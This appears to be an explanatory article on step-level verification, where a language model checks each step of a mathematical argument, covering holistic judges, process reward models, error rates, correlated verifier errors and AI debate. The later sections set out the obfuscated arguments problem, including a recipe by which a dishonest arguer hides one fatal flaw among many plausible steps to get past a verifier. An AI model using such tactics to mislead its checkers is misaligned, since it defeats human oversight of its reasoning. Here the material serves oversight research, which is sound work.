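# Step-level verification: using a second language model to check each step of an argument

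## Judging a whole answer and checking its steps

In step-level verification, a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) checks a written argument one step at a time, deciding whether each step follows from what came before. Researchers use the method mainly on mathematics written by other language models. Human experts don't have time to check all of that output, and a long proof can go wrong in one line while the rest looks fine.

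The model that writes the argument is the *solver*. A simpler method than checking each step is to use a *holistic judge*, a model that reads the whole answer and returns one verdict or score. A *step-level verifier* returns a separate verdict on each step. The same language model can fill all three roles if it is given a different question and different text for each.

### The holistic judge

People began using language models as judges around the time chat assistants appeared. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM means large language model. They proposed it because human rating is slow and expensive, and because open-ended questions have no answer key that a simple program could use to grade replies. Their judges compared two answers, graded one answer alone, or graded with a reference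 solution. On chat questions, the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other.

GPT-4 did worse on mathematics. The same team showed it pairs of answers to ten maths questions, each pair in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 trials it passed a wrong answer as correct. The count fell to 6 when the team prompted it to reason step by step, and to 3 when they included a reference solution in the prompt. In one elementary example, the answers it was judging misled GPT-4, although it could solve the problem when asked separately. Twenty trials with a model from 2023 can't be used to estimate failure rates today, but they show that a judge can accept a wrong solution to a problem it is able to solve.

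A holistic verdict is also hard to audit. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, note that a score does not record which premise the argument used, which move the stated reason allowed, or whether the argument relied on an unstated assumption. A holistic judge can explain its score, which Zheng and colleagues counted among the method's advantages. But the explanation may not cover every step, so a reader who receives "9 out of 10, clear and rigorous" cannot tell which lines the judge checked.

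Comparing the final answer with a key can miss errors in the steps. In an example from *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), a customer owes $476 for concert tickets. The solution puts the discount at $2 per ticket, then at two cents per ticket, and then computes 480 − 2 × 2 as 478, but it gives $476 as the final answer, so it would match the key. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues more generally that grading by outcome cannot distinguish a system that reasons soundly from one that exploits shortcuts.

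### One argument, checked both ways

Take this claim about whole numbers, with n greater than 1: if a² and b² leave the same remainder when divided by n, then n divides a − b or n divides a + b. A solver offers the following proof.

1. The remainders are equal, so n divides a² − b².
2. a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), so n divides (a − b)(a + b).
3. Since n divides this product, n divides a − b or n divides a + b.

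The claim is false. If n = 15, a = 4 and b = 1, the squares 16 and 1 both leave remainder 1 when divided by 15, yet 15 divides neither a − b = 3 nor a + b = 5. Steps 1 and 2 are sound. Step 3 would be sound if n were prime, because a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors, but the proof never establishes that n is prime. The primality of n is a *hidden premise*, an assumption that a step needs but that is neither stated earlier nor supplied by the reason given.

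In step-level verification, a step is a passage that adds a new claim, usually with a reason. Its available premises are the problem's assumptions and the results of earlier steps. The verifier has to decide whether the claim follows from these premises for the reason given.

Saldivar and Slivinski require every step to have one of three kinds of reason: a citation of a known result, a computation, or a fact from the problem statement. Step 2 is a computation, and multiplying out the brackets confirms it. Step 3 has to be a citation of Euclid's lemma, a theorem about primes, and whoever cites a theorem must show that its conditions hold. The verifier does not find "n is prime" among the premises, so it rejects the step.

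| | Holistic judge | Step-level verifier, at step 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sees | The claim and the whole proof | Premises: n > 1; n divides (a − b)(a + b). Step: n divides a − b or a + b |
| Question | Is this proof correct? | Does the step follow from these premises for the reason given? |
| Form of the reply | "Correct", or a score such as 0.9 | "No. 15 divides 3 × 5 but neither factor. The step needs n to be prime." |

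A good holistic judge may well catch this error, because it is famous and the proof is short. The table shows how the two tasks differ, and they differ in the same way when the proof has forty steps and the missing assumption is obscure.

### True, convincing, promising

It is easy to confuse whether a step follows with whether its conclusion is true. When n = 6 in the example, the conclusion of step 3 is true, because 6 divides a − b or a + b whenever a² and b² leave the same remainder on division by 6. But step 3 doesn't establish this, because a number can divide a product without dividing either factor, as 6 does with 2 × 3. Saldivar and Slivinski say explicitly that a true conclusion is not enough, and that the stated reason has to account for everything that changed.

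The reverse also happens. Suppose a fourth step applies step 3 to n = 15, a = 4 and b = 1, and concludes that 15 divides 3 or 5. That is false, but it does follow from step 3. Researchers label such steps in different ways:

- Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, count any step that rests on an earlier error as wrong. If step 1 has 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8, both are wrong.
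- Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, give it a label of its own, "accumulation error".
- *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test set of reasoning about sound recordings, passes a later step that only restates the position and fails one that uses the earlier error to get further.
- *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) works only with the position of the first error, on the ground that correctness may become ambiguous after it.

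The number of "wrong steps" in one dataset is therefore not comparable with the number in another.

How convincing an argument looks depends on its prose. Step 3 reads exactly as it would in a textbook that had already assumed n is prime, so its wording doesn't reveal that the assumption is missing. To test one crude form of persuasion, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and added to each a rephrased copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, preferred the padded version about 91% of the time, and GPT-4 about 9%. Persuasive prose can also mislead a step-level verifier, though the verifier has a narrower question to answer.

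The hardest confusion to avoid is between a valid step and a promising one, from which the solver is likely to reach the right final answer. It arises with *process reward models* (PRMs), models trained to give each step a numerical score. Developers adopted them after early experiments in mathematics in which feedback on steps worked better than feedback on final answers. The meaning of the score depends on how the training labels were produced. Having people mark each step right or wrong is expensive. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe the usual cheaper method: cut the solution off after a given step, have a model complete it eight times, and mark the step correct if any completion reaches the known answer. A softer version labels the step with the fraction of completions that reach that answer.

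This procedure measures how likely a step is to lead to the correct answer, which can differ from whether the step is valid. Suppose an exercise asks for every b from 0 to 5 whose square leaves the same remainder as 2² on division by 6. A solver that takes the invalid step 3 concludes that 6 divides b − 2 or b + 2, and still reaches the correct answer, 2 and 4. Each completion that continues correctly from there raises the invalid step's score. Conversely, a valid step in a hard problem scores zero if the model doing the completions never reaches the correct answer.

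Zhang and colleagues call a model that predicts eventual success a value model and reserve the name PRM for one that judges the current step. Their results suggest the distinction matters in practice. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions in two ways, by sampling completions and by having a language model read each step, and trained a PRM on each set of labels. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, the PRM trained on completions averaged 40.1 out of 100 and the one trained on the language model's labels averaged 46.5. A PRM trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples reached 56.5. When the task was to pick the best of eight answers, the ranking reversed by a small margin, with the completion-trained PRM first and the human-trained one last.

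Researchers do not yet agree on what "PRM" means. Pandit and colleagues write that PRMs measure only whether a step could lead to a correct answer, which is too broad a claim for models trained on human labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* notes that both definitions are in use. A model's training labels are therefore a safer guide to what it measures than its name.

A step can also be valid without being useful. For example, step 1 implies that n divides 5(a² − b²), but this does not help the proof. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) reports that standard PRMs often give such steps high scores, which is the right behaviour for a checker of correctness.

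### Choices in building a step-level verifier

Checking each step requires splitting the text into steps. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* uses the simplest rule, treating every new line as a new step. Pandit and colleagues told the solvers to mark their own steps. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tried chunks of a fixed number of lines, and a scheme that checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once it finds an error.

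The most ambitious option is to rewrite the proof before checking it. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite it as modules in ordinary language, each with its premises, conclusion and reasoning. The verifier then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it depends on are correct. The modules are laid out like proofs written for proof assistants (programs that check fully formal proofs mechanically), but they do not use a formal language. The model may repair or damage the argument without flagging the change, so the team added an optional pass that compares the rewritten proof with the original.

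In one olympiad solution that they tested, an early result established that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this result as if it showed that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign, which is a much stronger statement. This is the same kind of mistake as the n = 15 one, and the verifier caught it when the earlier result was written out beside the lemma.

It is less clear how much context the verifier should see. Mukherjee and colleagues define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it, and show the verifier only those. With GPT-4o on competition problems, this raised accuracy in labelling the steps of solutions with wrong final answers from 51% to 70%, compared with showing everything up to that point. On solutions with right final answers, accuracy fell from 99% to 92%. With only the premises, then, the verifier catches more errors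 but also rejects more sound steps. A sound step also looks unsupported if the selection leaves out a premise it needs. Barkallah and colleagues found that checking each original step, either alone or with the full solution, worked less well than checking their rewritten modules. I don't take this as a case against narrow context, because an original step often relies on definitions from earlier in the text, and the rewriting puts those back.

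A verifier can judge a step with a number or a written critique. Training procedures need numbers, but a critique is easier to audit. For example, if the critique is that 15 divides 3 × 5 but divides neither 3 nor 5, anyone can confirm it in a few seconds, whereas a score of 0.2 for step 3 gives a reader nothing to confirm.

The step verdicts must then be combined into one verdict on the argument. Pandit and colleagues apply the strict rule of mathematics, under which one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong. When steps are scored instead, the result depends heavily on the formula. Suppose nine steps score 0.99 and one scores 0.1. Multiplying the scores, as Zhang and colleagues do, gives 0.09. The geometric mean, which *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* adopts as a milder alternative to taking the minimum, gives 0.79, which largely hides the bad step. Barkallah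 and colleagues give all the error reports to another model, which discounts typos and harmless ambiguities according to how strict the user wants to be.

Verdicts also vary from run to run, so builders often repeat the check. Under *pessimistic aggregation*, they reject the argument if any run reports an error. Huang and colleagues found that this steadily improved verification, while a majority vote changed almost nothing. Their explanation is that a single run is unlikely to spot a subtle error, so the runs that do spot it are outvoted. But each extra run also adds another chance of rejecting a sound proof.

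### Counting the mistakes

A checker can fail by *false acceptance*, passing a flawed step, or by *false rejection*, refusing a sound one. Hard2Verify, the test set that Pandit and colleagues built, has 1,860 steps from solutions that models wrote to olympiad-level problems, with labels from human experts. The rates reported for GPT-5 as verifier correspond to these counts:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
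| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound steps | 1,019 | 61 (false rejections) | 1,080 |
| Flawed steps | 166 (false acceptances) | 614 | 780 |

The *error detection rate* is the share of flawed steps that the verifier rejects, here 614 of 780, or 79%. It accepts 94% of the sound steps. *Balanced F1* is the harmonic mean of these two rates (twice their product divided by their sum), here 86%. It is low when either rate is low. GPT-4.1, an older model, accepted 98% of the sound steps but caught only 14% of the flawed ones, so its balanced F1 is 25%, even though its plain accuracy is 63%.

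Rejection rates are higher when the same verdicts are counted by solution instead of by step, because rejecting any one step counts as rejecting the whole solution. GPT-5 rejected 94% of flawed solutions, compared with 79% of flawed steps. It also rejected 14% of fully sound solutions, compared with 6% of sound steps.

Published figures need careful reading because researchers differ on which class they call "positive". Pandit and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, treat sound work as positive, so their "true negative rate" is the error detection rate, and the 166 flawed steps accepted as sound are false positives. Barkallah and colleagues use the same test set but treat "contains an error" as positive, which makes the error detection rate "recall" and those 166 steps false negatives.

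They also report precision, the share of rejections that are correct. In the table, it is 614 of 675, or 91%. Precision depends on how common errors are. If only one step in a hundred were flawed and GPT-5's two rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 12%.

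## Theory: why a step-by-step checker should be harder to persuade

When the same language model serves as both holistic judge and step-level verifier, any difference in how easily it accepts a bad argument must come from the question it gets and the text it sees. Researchers give several reasons to expect the step-level verifier to do better, but these depend on different assumptions and imply gains in different places.

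### A narrower question

A holistic judge has to estimate whether a whole argument is right, and almost anything can count as evidence for that. Confident prose, standard notation and a familiar conclusion probably do correlate with correctness in much of a model's training text, so it is reasonable for the judge to give them some weight. But a wrong argument can easily have all of these features.

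Those cues are irrelevant to the step-level question. Whether "n divides a − b or n divides a + b" follows from "n divides (a − b)(a + b)" depends only on the premises, the claim and the reason. A hesitant tone in the rest of the proof, or a famous name attached to it, doesn't change the right answer. The appeal of the conclusion doesn't either, since a step with a true conclusion still fails if the stated reason doesn't support it.

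Tone has no bearing on whether a step is correct, but it may still sway a model's verdict, especially if the model can see the whole text. Theoria, the system that Saldivar and Slivinski built, gives each judge the problem and the full proof before asking it about one step, so the judge still reads the persuasive prose. Barkallah and colleagues show their verifier one module and the statements that the module relies on, which removes most of the surrounding prose but leaves the wording of the step itself.

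Saldivar and Slivinski also warn their judges that language models fabricate things, and ask them to look for errors. Those instructions could make a judge harder to persuade whether its question is narrow or broad. It is plausible that a narrow question also makes a judge harder to persuade, but they did not vary tone or confidence to test this.

If a proof is split into forty steps and only one is flawed, a solver has to fool the verifier only once, at that step. Checking each step therefore makes the verifier harder to fool only if it judges the flawed step more reliably than it would judge the whole proof.

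### Bringing hidden premises into view

Saldivar and Slivinski separate two ways in which an error can survive. In an *exposure failure*, the text shows nothing at the flawed point that a correct verifier would reject. In a *judge failure*, the flaw is there to see and the judge overlooks it. The chance of a miss is then

P(miss) = P(not exposed) + P(exposed) × P(judge misses | exposed).

Suppose that ordinary prose leaves 40% of some kind of error unexposed, and that a judge overlooks 20% of the rest. The judge then misses 52% of these errors (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20). If a different format cuts the unexposed share to 5%, the same judge misses only 24% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20), even though it still overlooks 20% of the exposed errors.

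To get such a cut, they have a model rewrite the argument as a series of *states*. A state lists what the argument has established so far and what it still has to find. Each step leads from one state to the next and carries one reason. Write Δ for everything that changes between the two states, such as claims added, removed or strengthened, and L for the changes that the reason permits in that situation. The verifier should accept the step only if

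Δ ⊆ L,

which means that every change is among the permitted ones. Any premise that the reason needs must also be in the state already.

Before step 3 of the n = 15 proof, the state contains n > 1, the equal remainders, and "n divides (a − b)(a + b)". The step adds "n divides a − b or n divides a + b", which is Δ. The only reason given in the prose is that n divides the product, so the rewriter has to name a further reason, presumably Euclid's lemma. The lemma requires n to be prime, and the state does not include this, so the new claim lies outside L. The rewriter could first insert "n is prime", but that is also a change, and nothing in the problem justifies it.

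In the original prose, the error was a hidden premise, and a reader had to think of primality unprompted to notice it. In the rewritten version, the error is a misapplied theorem, and anyone can compare the named lemma's condition with the state. If the original had named the lemma, rewriting it would not have made the error easier to see. Rewriting doesn't expose arithmetic errors either, since 7 × 8 = 54 is as visible in a paragraph as in a list of states.

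Saldivar and Slivinski predict from this reasoning that their format will help the checker detect hidden premises and invented citations, but will help little or not at all with arithmetic errors or misapplied theorems. The results of their own later experiment with planted errors matched this prediction.

The prediction about invented citations has weaker support than the one about hidden premises, because a made-up theorem is visible in ordinary prose too. The step-by-step format gives a judge the sole job of checking whether the theorem exists and applies, which changes the judge's task more than it changes what the text reveals. The categories also overlap. Step 3 could count as a hidden premise or a misapplied theorem, depending on whether the solver named Euclid's lemma.

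Saldivar and Slivinski prove that, under their rule, a correct verifier always catches a hidden premise. Either the premise appears in a state as a change that no reason permits, or it is absent and the record of the argument is incomplete. The proof is short because it assumes that the rewriting records every change and that the verifier can tell whether a reason covers each one. In practice, language models do both the rewriting and the verifying.

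If the rewriter adds "n is prime" to the starting facts when the problem doesn't say so, every later step is still valid, so a separate judge compares the starting state with the problem. No software computes the difference between two states, so a judge has to find it by reading, which is harder when the rewriter paraphrases a whole state to change one line.

Ordinary mathematical writing also leaves out much that nobody disputes, and a verifier that required all of it would reject many good proofs. Theoria therefore overrules a rejection if every objection in it is pedantic. It can also add a missing assumption as a convention if practitioners would take the assumption for granted and a published source supports it. Either exception can let a hidden premise through. For example, if the n = 15 proof had used the letter p, which number theorists usually reserve for primes, a lenient model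 might have added primality as a convention, although the claim was about every whole number greater than 1. Saldivar and Slivinski list this kind of mistake among the ways their system can fail.

### Less text in each check

Barkallah and colleagues argue that a proof is easier to check if it consists of modules, because each check involves only a short text. Someone checking a whole proof has to keep track of definitions and results from many pages back.

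Each module has its own premises, conclusion and proof, and two structures connect the modules. One is the *dependency graph*, which has an arrow from one module to another whenever the first module's proof uses the second's conclusion. The graph must not contain loops, because if modules A and B relied on each other, both could pass their own checks without the proof establishing either conclusion. If there are no loops and every module is correct given the modules it uses, the whole proof is correct.

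The other structure, the *scope forest*, records inherited premises. The modules below a line such as "in this section, n is a whole number greater than 1" inherit that premise without repeating it. Each module has at most one parent, so it cannot inherit two conflicting settings.

In the n = 15 proof, the assumptions about n, a and b are stated at the top and apply to all three steps. Step 2 uses the conclusion of step 1, and step 3 uses the conclusion of step 2. The verifier can check step 3 without seeing step 1, by reading the assumptions, the conclusion of step 2 ("n divides (a − b)(a + b)") and step 3 itself.

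The theorem applies to proofs in which no module's premises, conclusion or proof is longer than some fixed length L, and chains of inheritance are at most D levels deep. Naming another module takes at least one character, so one module can use at most L others. To check a module, the verifier has to read it, the statements of the modules it uses, and the premises of its ancestors. Their total length is at most a constant times L(L + D + 1), which does not depend on the number of modules. A proof with ten times as many modules needs ten times as many checks, but the limit on the length of each check stays the same. If a single check covered the whole proof, its input would grow with the proof.

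The formula gives a very loose practical limit. With L = 1,000 characters and D = 3, the limit is about a million characters even before the constant, which is longer than most proofs. Measurements are more informative, and Barkallah and colleagues found that on olympiad-level solutions the average module check did not get longer as the proofs did.

For any fixed method of checking a module, the theorem shows that a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) of fixed size can carry the method out within the limit. This holds even for a method that accepts every module, so the theorem doesn't show that the verdicts will be accurate. Barkallah and colleagues expect short inputs to improve verdicts because of "context rot", the tendency of language models to do worse as their input grows. This is reasonable, but it rests on observation and assumes that the argument has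 been faithfully rewritten into short modules. Short inputs alone don't seem to be enough, since checking the original steps on their own gave weaker results.

An experiment can distinguish the two arguments. If the benefit comes from shorter inputs, the judge should detect every kind of error better, including arithmetic errors, and the gain should grow with the length of the proof. If the benefit comes from exposure, arithmetic errors should show no gain at any length. Saldivar and Slivinski accept that isolating a step may make the judge's task easier, but their prediction does not depend on this.

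### Adding up the verdicts

Suppose a verifier checks a proof with 20 steps, and it catches a flawed step 80% of the time and falsely rejects a sound one 2% of the time. Assume that its errors are independent and that it rejects the whole proof if it rejects any step.

A sound proof passes only if the verifier accepts all 20 steps, which has probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A proof with one flaw passes if the verifier misses the flaw and accepts the other 19 steps, which has probability 0.20 × 0.98¹⁹, or about 14%.

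So the verifier rejects a third of the sound proofs, even though it accepts 98% of sound steps. The problem is worse for longer proofs. With 100 steps, only 13% of sound proofs would pass. To bring that back to 67%, the verifier would have to cut its false rejections to 0.4% per step. This is a good reason for builders to work on filtering out pedantic objections.

Pessimistic aggregation with three runs checks each step three times. A sound proof then passes with probability 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. A proof with one flaw passes with probability 0.20³ × 0.98⁵⁷, or about 0.25%.

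The ratio of the two pass rates measures how much a pass should raise confidence that a proof is sound. It is 4.9 after one run and 4.9³, or about 118, after three. If half of the submitted proofs are sound and the rest have one flaw each, a proof that passes one run has an 83% chance of being sound, and a proof that passes all three has a 99% chance. However, requiring three passes rejects 70% of the sound proofs, which may be acceptable where a solver can easily answer the objections or write another proof.

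### When the checks share a blind spot

These figures depend heavily on the runs being independent. Suppose the verifier catches the same 80% of flaws on every run and misses the rest, perhaps because it repeats the same mistake about a theorem. The results of a single run would be the same as before. The table shows the results of three runs for this case and for a milder one, in which the verifier always catches half of the flaws and has a 60% chance of catching each of the others on each run.

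| | Sound proof passes | Proof with one flaw passes | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One run | 67% | 14% | 4.9 |
| Three runs, independent errors | 30% | 0.25% | 118 |
| Three runs, half of the flaws harder to catch | 30% | 1.0% | 29 |
| Three runs, one flaw in five never caught | 30% | 6.3% | 4.7 |

In the last row, the two extra runs more than halve the share of sound proofs that pass, but a pass is no better evidence than after one run. If the verifier also makes the same false rejections each time, the extra runs repeat the first one and the pass rates return to 67% and 14%.

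Language models do share errors to a large extent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of everyday sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then converted the average correlation φ between the errors of two models into a number of effective votes:

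effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models. Independent errors have φ = 0 and give k votes, while identical errors have φ = 1 and give one. The measured φ was 0.39, so nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and by the formula no number of further models with the same correlation could bring the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made the correlation slightly stronger.

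The task resembles a step check, but the result doesn't transfer directly. Everyday sentences are often ambiguous, and some of the "errors" are cases on which people disagreed too. Ambiguity is not the whole explanation, though, because the count rose only to 2.7 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also studied majority votes among different models, whereas pessimistic aggregation lets a flaw through only when every run misses it. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. But in about half of those errors the models marked a contradiction where people did not, which in a step-level verifier would be a shared false rejection.

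Repeated checks of proofs show the same problem. Barkallah and colleagues ran a holistic judge several times on research-level proofs and pooled every error it reported. The first run found 54% of the errors that human referees had identified, and further runs added almost nothing. If each run's misses had been independent of the others', three runs would have found 90%.

Huang and colleagues got a better result when they tested GPT-5-mini on olympiad solutions. A single check of the whole proof accepted 92% of the sound solutions and caught about 68% of the flawed ones, a figure inferred from their balanced F1. Their scheme of up to seven checks, first on the whole proof and then on smaller parts, accepted 86% and caught 84%. Seven independent checks at the original rates would have caught nearly every flawed solution but accepted only 57% of the sound ones. The comparison is rough because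 the later checks focus on parts of the proof, but it suggests that repeated checks bring smaller gains and smaller losses than independent checks would.

Errors also cluster within a single run. In the Hard2Verify counts given earlier, GPT-5 rejected about 6% of sound steps. The solutions averaged 9.3 steps, so if its errors were independent, it would have rejected around 42% of the fully sound solutions, but it rejected 14%. The 6% figure includes sound steps from flawed solutions, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap is wide. The clustering helps here because it concentrates the false rejections in fewer proofs.

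Some training methods require a verifier to grade many answers to the same problem. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports that a verifier's errors on such a group of answers are dependent, possibly because some problems are harder to grade. Adding more verifiers to a majority vote does not remove that dependence.

One remedy is to add a signal that doesn't come from another language model. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) looks for such a signal and argues that an average, such as the number of effective votes, can hide the value of a signal that helps only in a small set of cases. It cites a system that uses a symbolic logic program when five models split three to two. That would catch some flaws when the vote is close, but if all five models miss a flaw, there is no split and the system doesn't use the program.

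### Older roots

Saldivar and Slivinski compare their design with interactive proof systems, in which a verifier checks an argument from a prover it doesn't trust. Babai and Moran, and Goldwasser and Sipser, analysed these systems in the 1980s. In an Arthur–Merlin protocol, a powerful prover, Merlin, tries to convince Arthur, a verifier who has limited computing time and can toss coins. If the claim is false, no prover may convince Arthur more than a fixed fraction of the time, say one third. Arthur tosses fresh coins in each round, so a false claim has at most a one in 27 chance of passing three rounds.

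Language-model verifiers have neither assurance. Nobody has proved a limit on how often the best possible solver could fool one, and repeated runs reuse the same trained network. Saldivar and Slivinski use the comparison to ask which form of argument makes the verifier's job manageable.

An early method for language models was to show the verifier only the premises a step needs. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write its solutions as numbered statements, beginning with the facts in the question. Each later step listed the numbers of the statements it used. The same model then checked one step at a time. The tests covered six sets of problems, mostly arithmetic and competition mathematics. Human annotators had judged 50 of the solutions in each set sound and 50 flawed.

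| What GPT-3.5 saw | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole solution | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step and all earlier statements | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step and only its listed premises | 85% | 54% | 69% |
| The same, with no worked example in the prompt | 75% | 31% | 53% |

As a holistic judge, GPT-3.5 accepted almost everything. Checking step by step made it far more critical, and removing irrelevant statements then improved both rates. The improvement in both rates may not generalize, since false rejections rose when Mukherjee and colleagues narrowed the premises for GPT-4o. As the last row shows, the verifier did hardly better than chance when it had the narrow context but no worked example of a check. The first row also differs from the others in format, because the holistic judge read ordinary prose and the step-level verifier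 read numbered statements.

The method did not help on one set of problems, which involved joining the last letters of several words. GPT-3.5 caught only 6% of the flawed solutions, whether it read them whole or in steps. Ling and colleagues suspect this is because each step depends on all the earlier ones. In such an argument the list of needed premises keeps growing, so the short modules that Barkallah and colleagues assume may not exist.

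Ling and colleagues had GPT-3.5 check each step of solutions to simple addition and subtraction problems one, three, five or ten times, and took a majority vote. It caught between 38% and 40% of the wrong solutions regardless of the number of checks. If each check had an independent 38% chance of catching any given flaw, a majority vote over five checks would have caught only about 28%. The steady rate suggests that GPT-3.5 caught some flaws almost every time and others almost never.

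Their format is also looser about premises than Saldivar and Slivinski's. A step may rely on common knowledge without listing it, such as the fact that November has 30 days, so the verifier has to decide which unlisted premises are harmless. *VeryTrace* (2026) is stricter and requires every premise to be an initial fact, an assumption from the context or an earlier claim. It chooses how to verify each step by its type, and uses a program to recompute calculations. But listing premises does not help if the solver has misread the question. In one problem that Ling and colleagues describe, GPT-3.5 was counting a girl's pennies and converted her ten quarters into 250 more, and their verifier missed the mistake.

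## Theory: when the steps themselves are hard to check

The calculations so far assumed that a verifier rejects flawed steps more often than sound ones. Suppose instead that it can't tell them apart and rejects 1% of each. A sound 100-step proof then passes 37% of the time, and so does a flawed one of the same length, so a pass is no evidence that the proof is sound. Running the check three times doesn't help, because the two kinds of proof still pass equally often.

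So splitting an argument helps only if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole. They were easier in the n = 15 proof, since anyone who knows Euclid's lemma can see what step 3 lacks. But the claim that some 600-digit number is prime can be split into "it has no prime factor below X" and "it has no prime factor above X". Each piece is shorter than a full proof, yet if the number is composite, deciding which piece is false can be as hard as finding a factor.

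### A flaw that nobody can locate

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that a dishonest arguer can exploit this. Barnes and Christiano were testing AI debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems in which two models argue for different answers and a human judges. The debaters in their tests were people, and the questions were physics problems too hard for the judges. The debaters broke each claim into subclaims and argued about one of them, repeating this until they reached something the judge could decide.

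A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a few fatal errors that neither debater could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the honest one can only reply that each step has a small chance of being false. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument in which almost any step they examine is fine.

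Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. The dishonest debater says it is prime because it has no prime factor below X and none above X, with X chosen so that the two claims look equally doubtful. The honest debater can run a primality test, a quick calculation that shows a number is composite without finding its factors. The result proves that at least one of the two claims is false. But a debater who could always say which claim is false, for smaller and smaller ranges, could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest and dishonest arguments look too different. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell apart.

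They also give a recipe for defending any false claim F. The arguer picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of these is false, and nobody knows which. The arguer can split each claim again in the same way. To defend A, the arguer picks another uncertain statement B and asserts "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". However many times the arguer repeats this, exactly one of the final claims is false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, each more than 99% likely to be true, and F follows validly from them.

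### Thresholds and further splitting

Suppose an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is false, with every position equally likely. A calibrated verifier that can't tell which step is false assigns each one a 99% probability of being true, so every step passes a 95% threshold. But the argument certainly contains a false step, so it doesn't support its conclusion.

Multiplying the scores gives 37%, which is more cautious but still wrong, because it treats the errors as independent. The step scores alone don't determine the chance that the whole argument is sound:

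| How the possible errors are related | Score of each step | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the steps are right or all are wrong | 99% | 99% |
| The errors are independent | 99% | 37% |
| Exactly one step is wrong | 99% | 0% |

Raising the threshold to 99.5% would reject this argument, along with every sound argument whose steps the verifier scores as equally uncertain. It also wouldn't stop a solver that writes 1,000 steps with one false, because a verifier that can't identify the false step should give each step a 99.9% probability of being correct. In general, an argument with one hidden flaw among n steps passes any threshold below 1 − 1/n.

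To guarantee that the whole argument is right, the threshold for each step must therefore rise with the argument's length. To be 95% sure that all 100 steps are right, regardless of how errors in different steps are related, the verifier must be 99.95% sure of each. Human judges rarely have grounds for that much confidence. In the physics debates, they often had to be at least 99% confident about the smallest claims to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable.

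Splitting the steps further spreads the same doubt over more steps. It would help if one of the new steps were false in a way the verifier could recognise, but a solver can hide a flaw by choosing splits that avoid this. Spot checks are also weak. If one step in 100 is flawed, a perfect check of ten steps chosen at random finds the flaw one time in ten.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a long argument deserves trust only if it is short enough for random checking to find a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only if it contains many flaws. They add that anyone who can check every step doesn't need a debate, and can instead have both sides write out their arguments in full and run a model over them. This is step-level verification, and it works if the model recognises the false step.

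A strict verifier also guards against the recipe above, because it checks whether the stated reason establishes the claim. It rejects "if B, then A" when no reason is given, however likely the statement is to be true. Obfuscation is therefore more dangerous when a verifier scores each step for plausibility and passes those above a threshold, or when the steps rest on evidence that can't amount to proof.

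It is unknown how often the trick would work for a language model. Barnes and Christiano gave examples from human debates but no success rate, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

### Prover-estimator debate

The main reply relieves the critic of having to find the flaw. It comes from Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The main theorem of an early version contained an error, which three new co-authors found and fixed. The corrected version, from July 2026, has two players. The *prover* is the solver, and the *estimator* only has to say how likely each claim is. A debate runs as follows:

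1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes, and the prover gets a small payment that is likelier the more the estimator agrees with its answer.
2. The prover bets that the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into a few subclaims, whose truth would settle the claim by an agreed rule.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. If these imply a different probability for the original claim than the estimator gave before, the prover wins or loses in proportion to the gap, depending on the direction of its bet.
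4. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for that subclaim with higher stakes.
5. In the last round a human judges the remaining claim directly, and that verdict settles the last bet.

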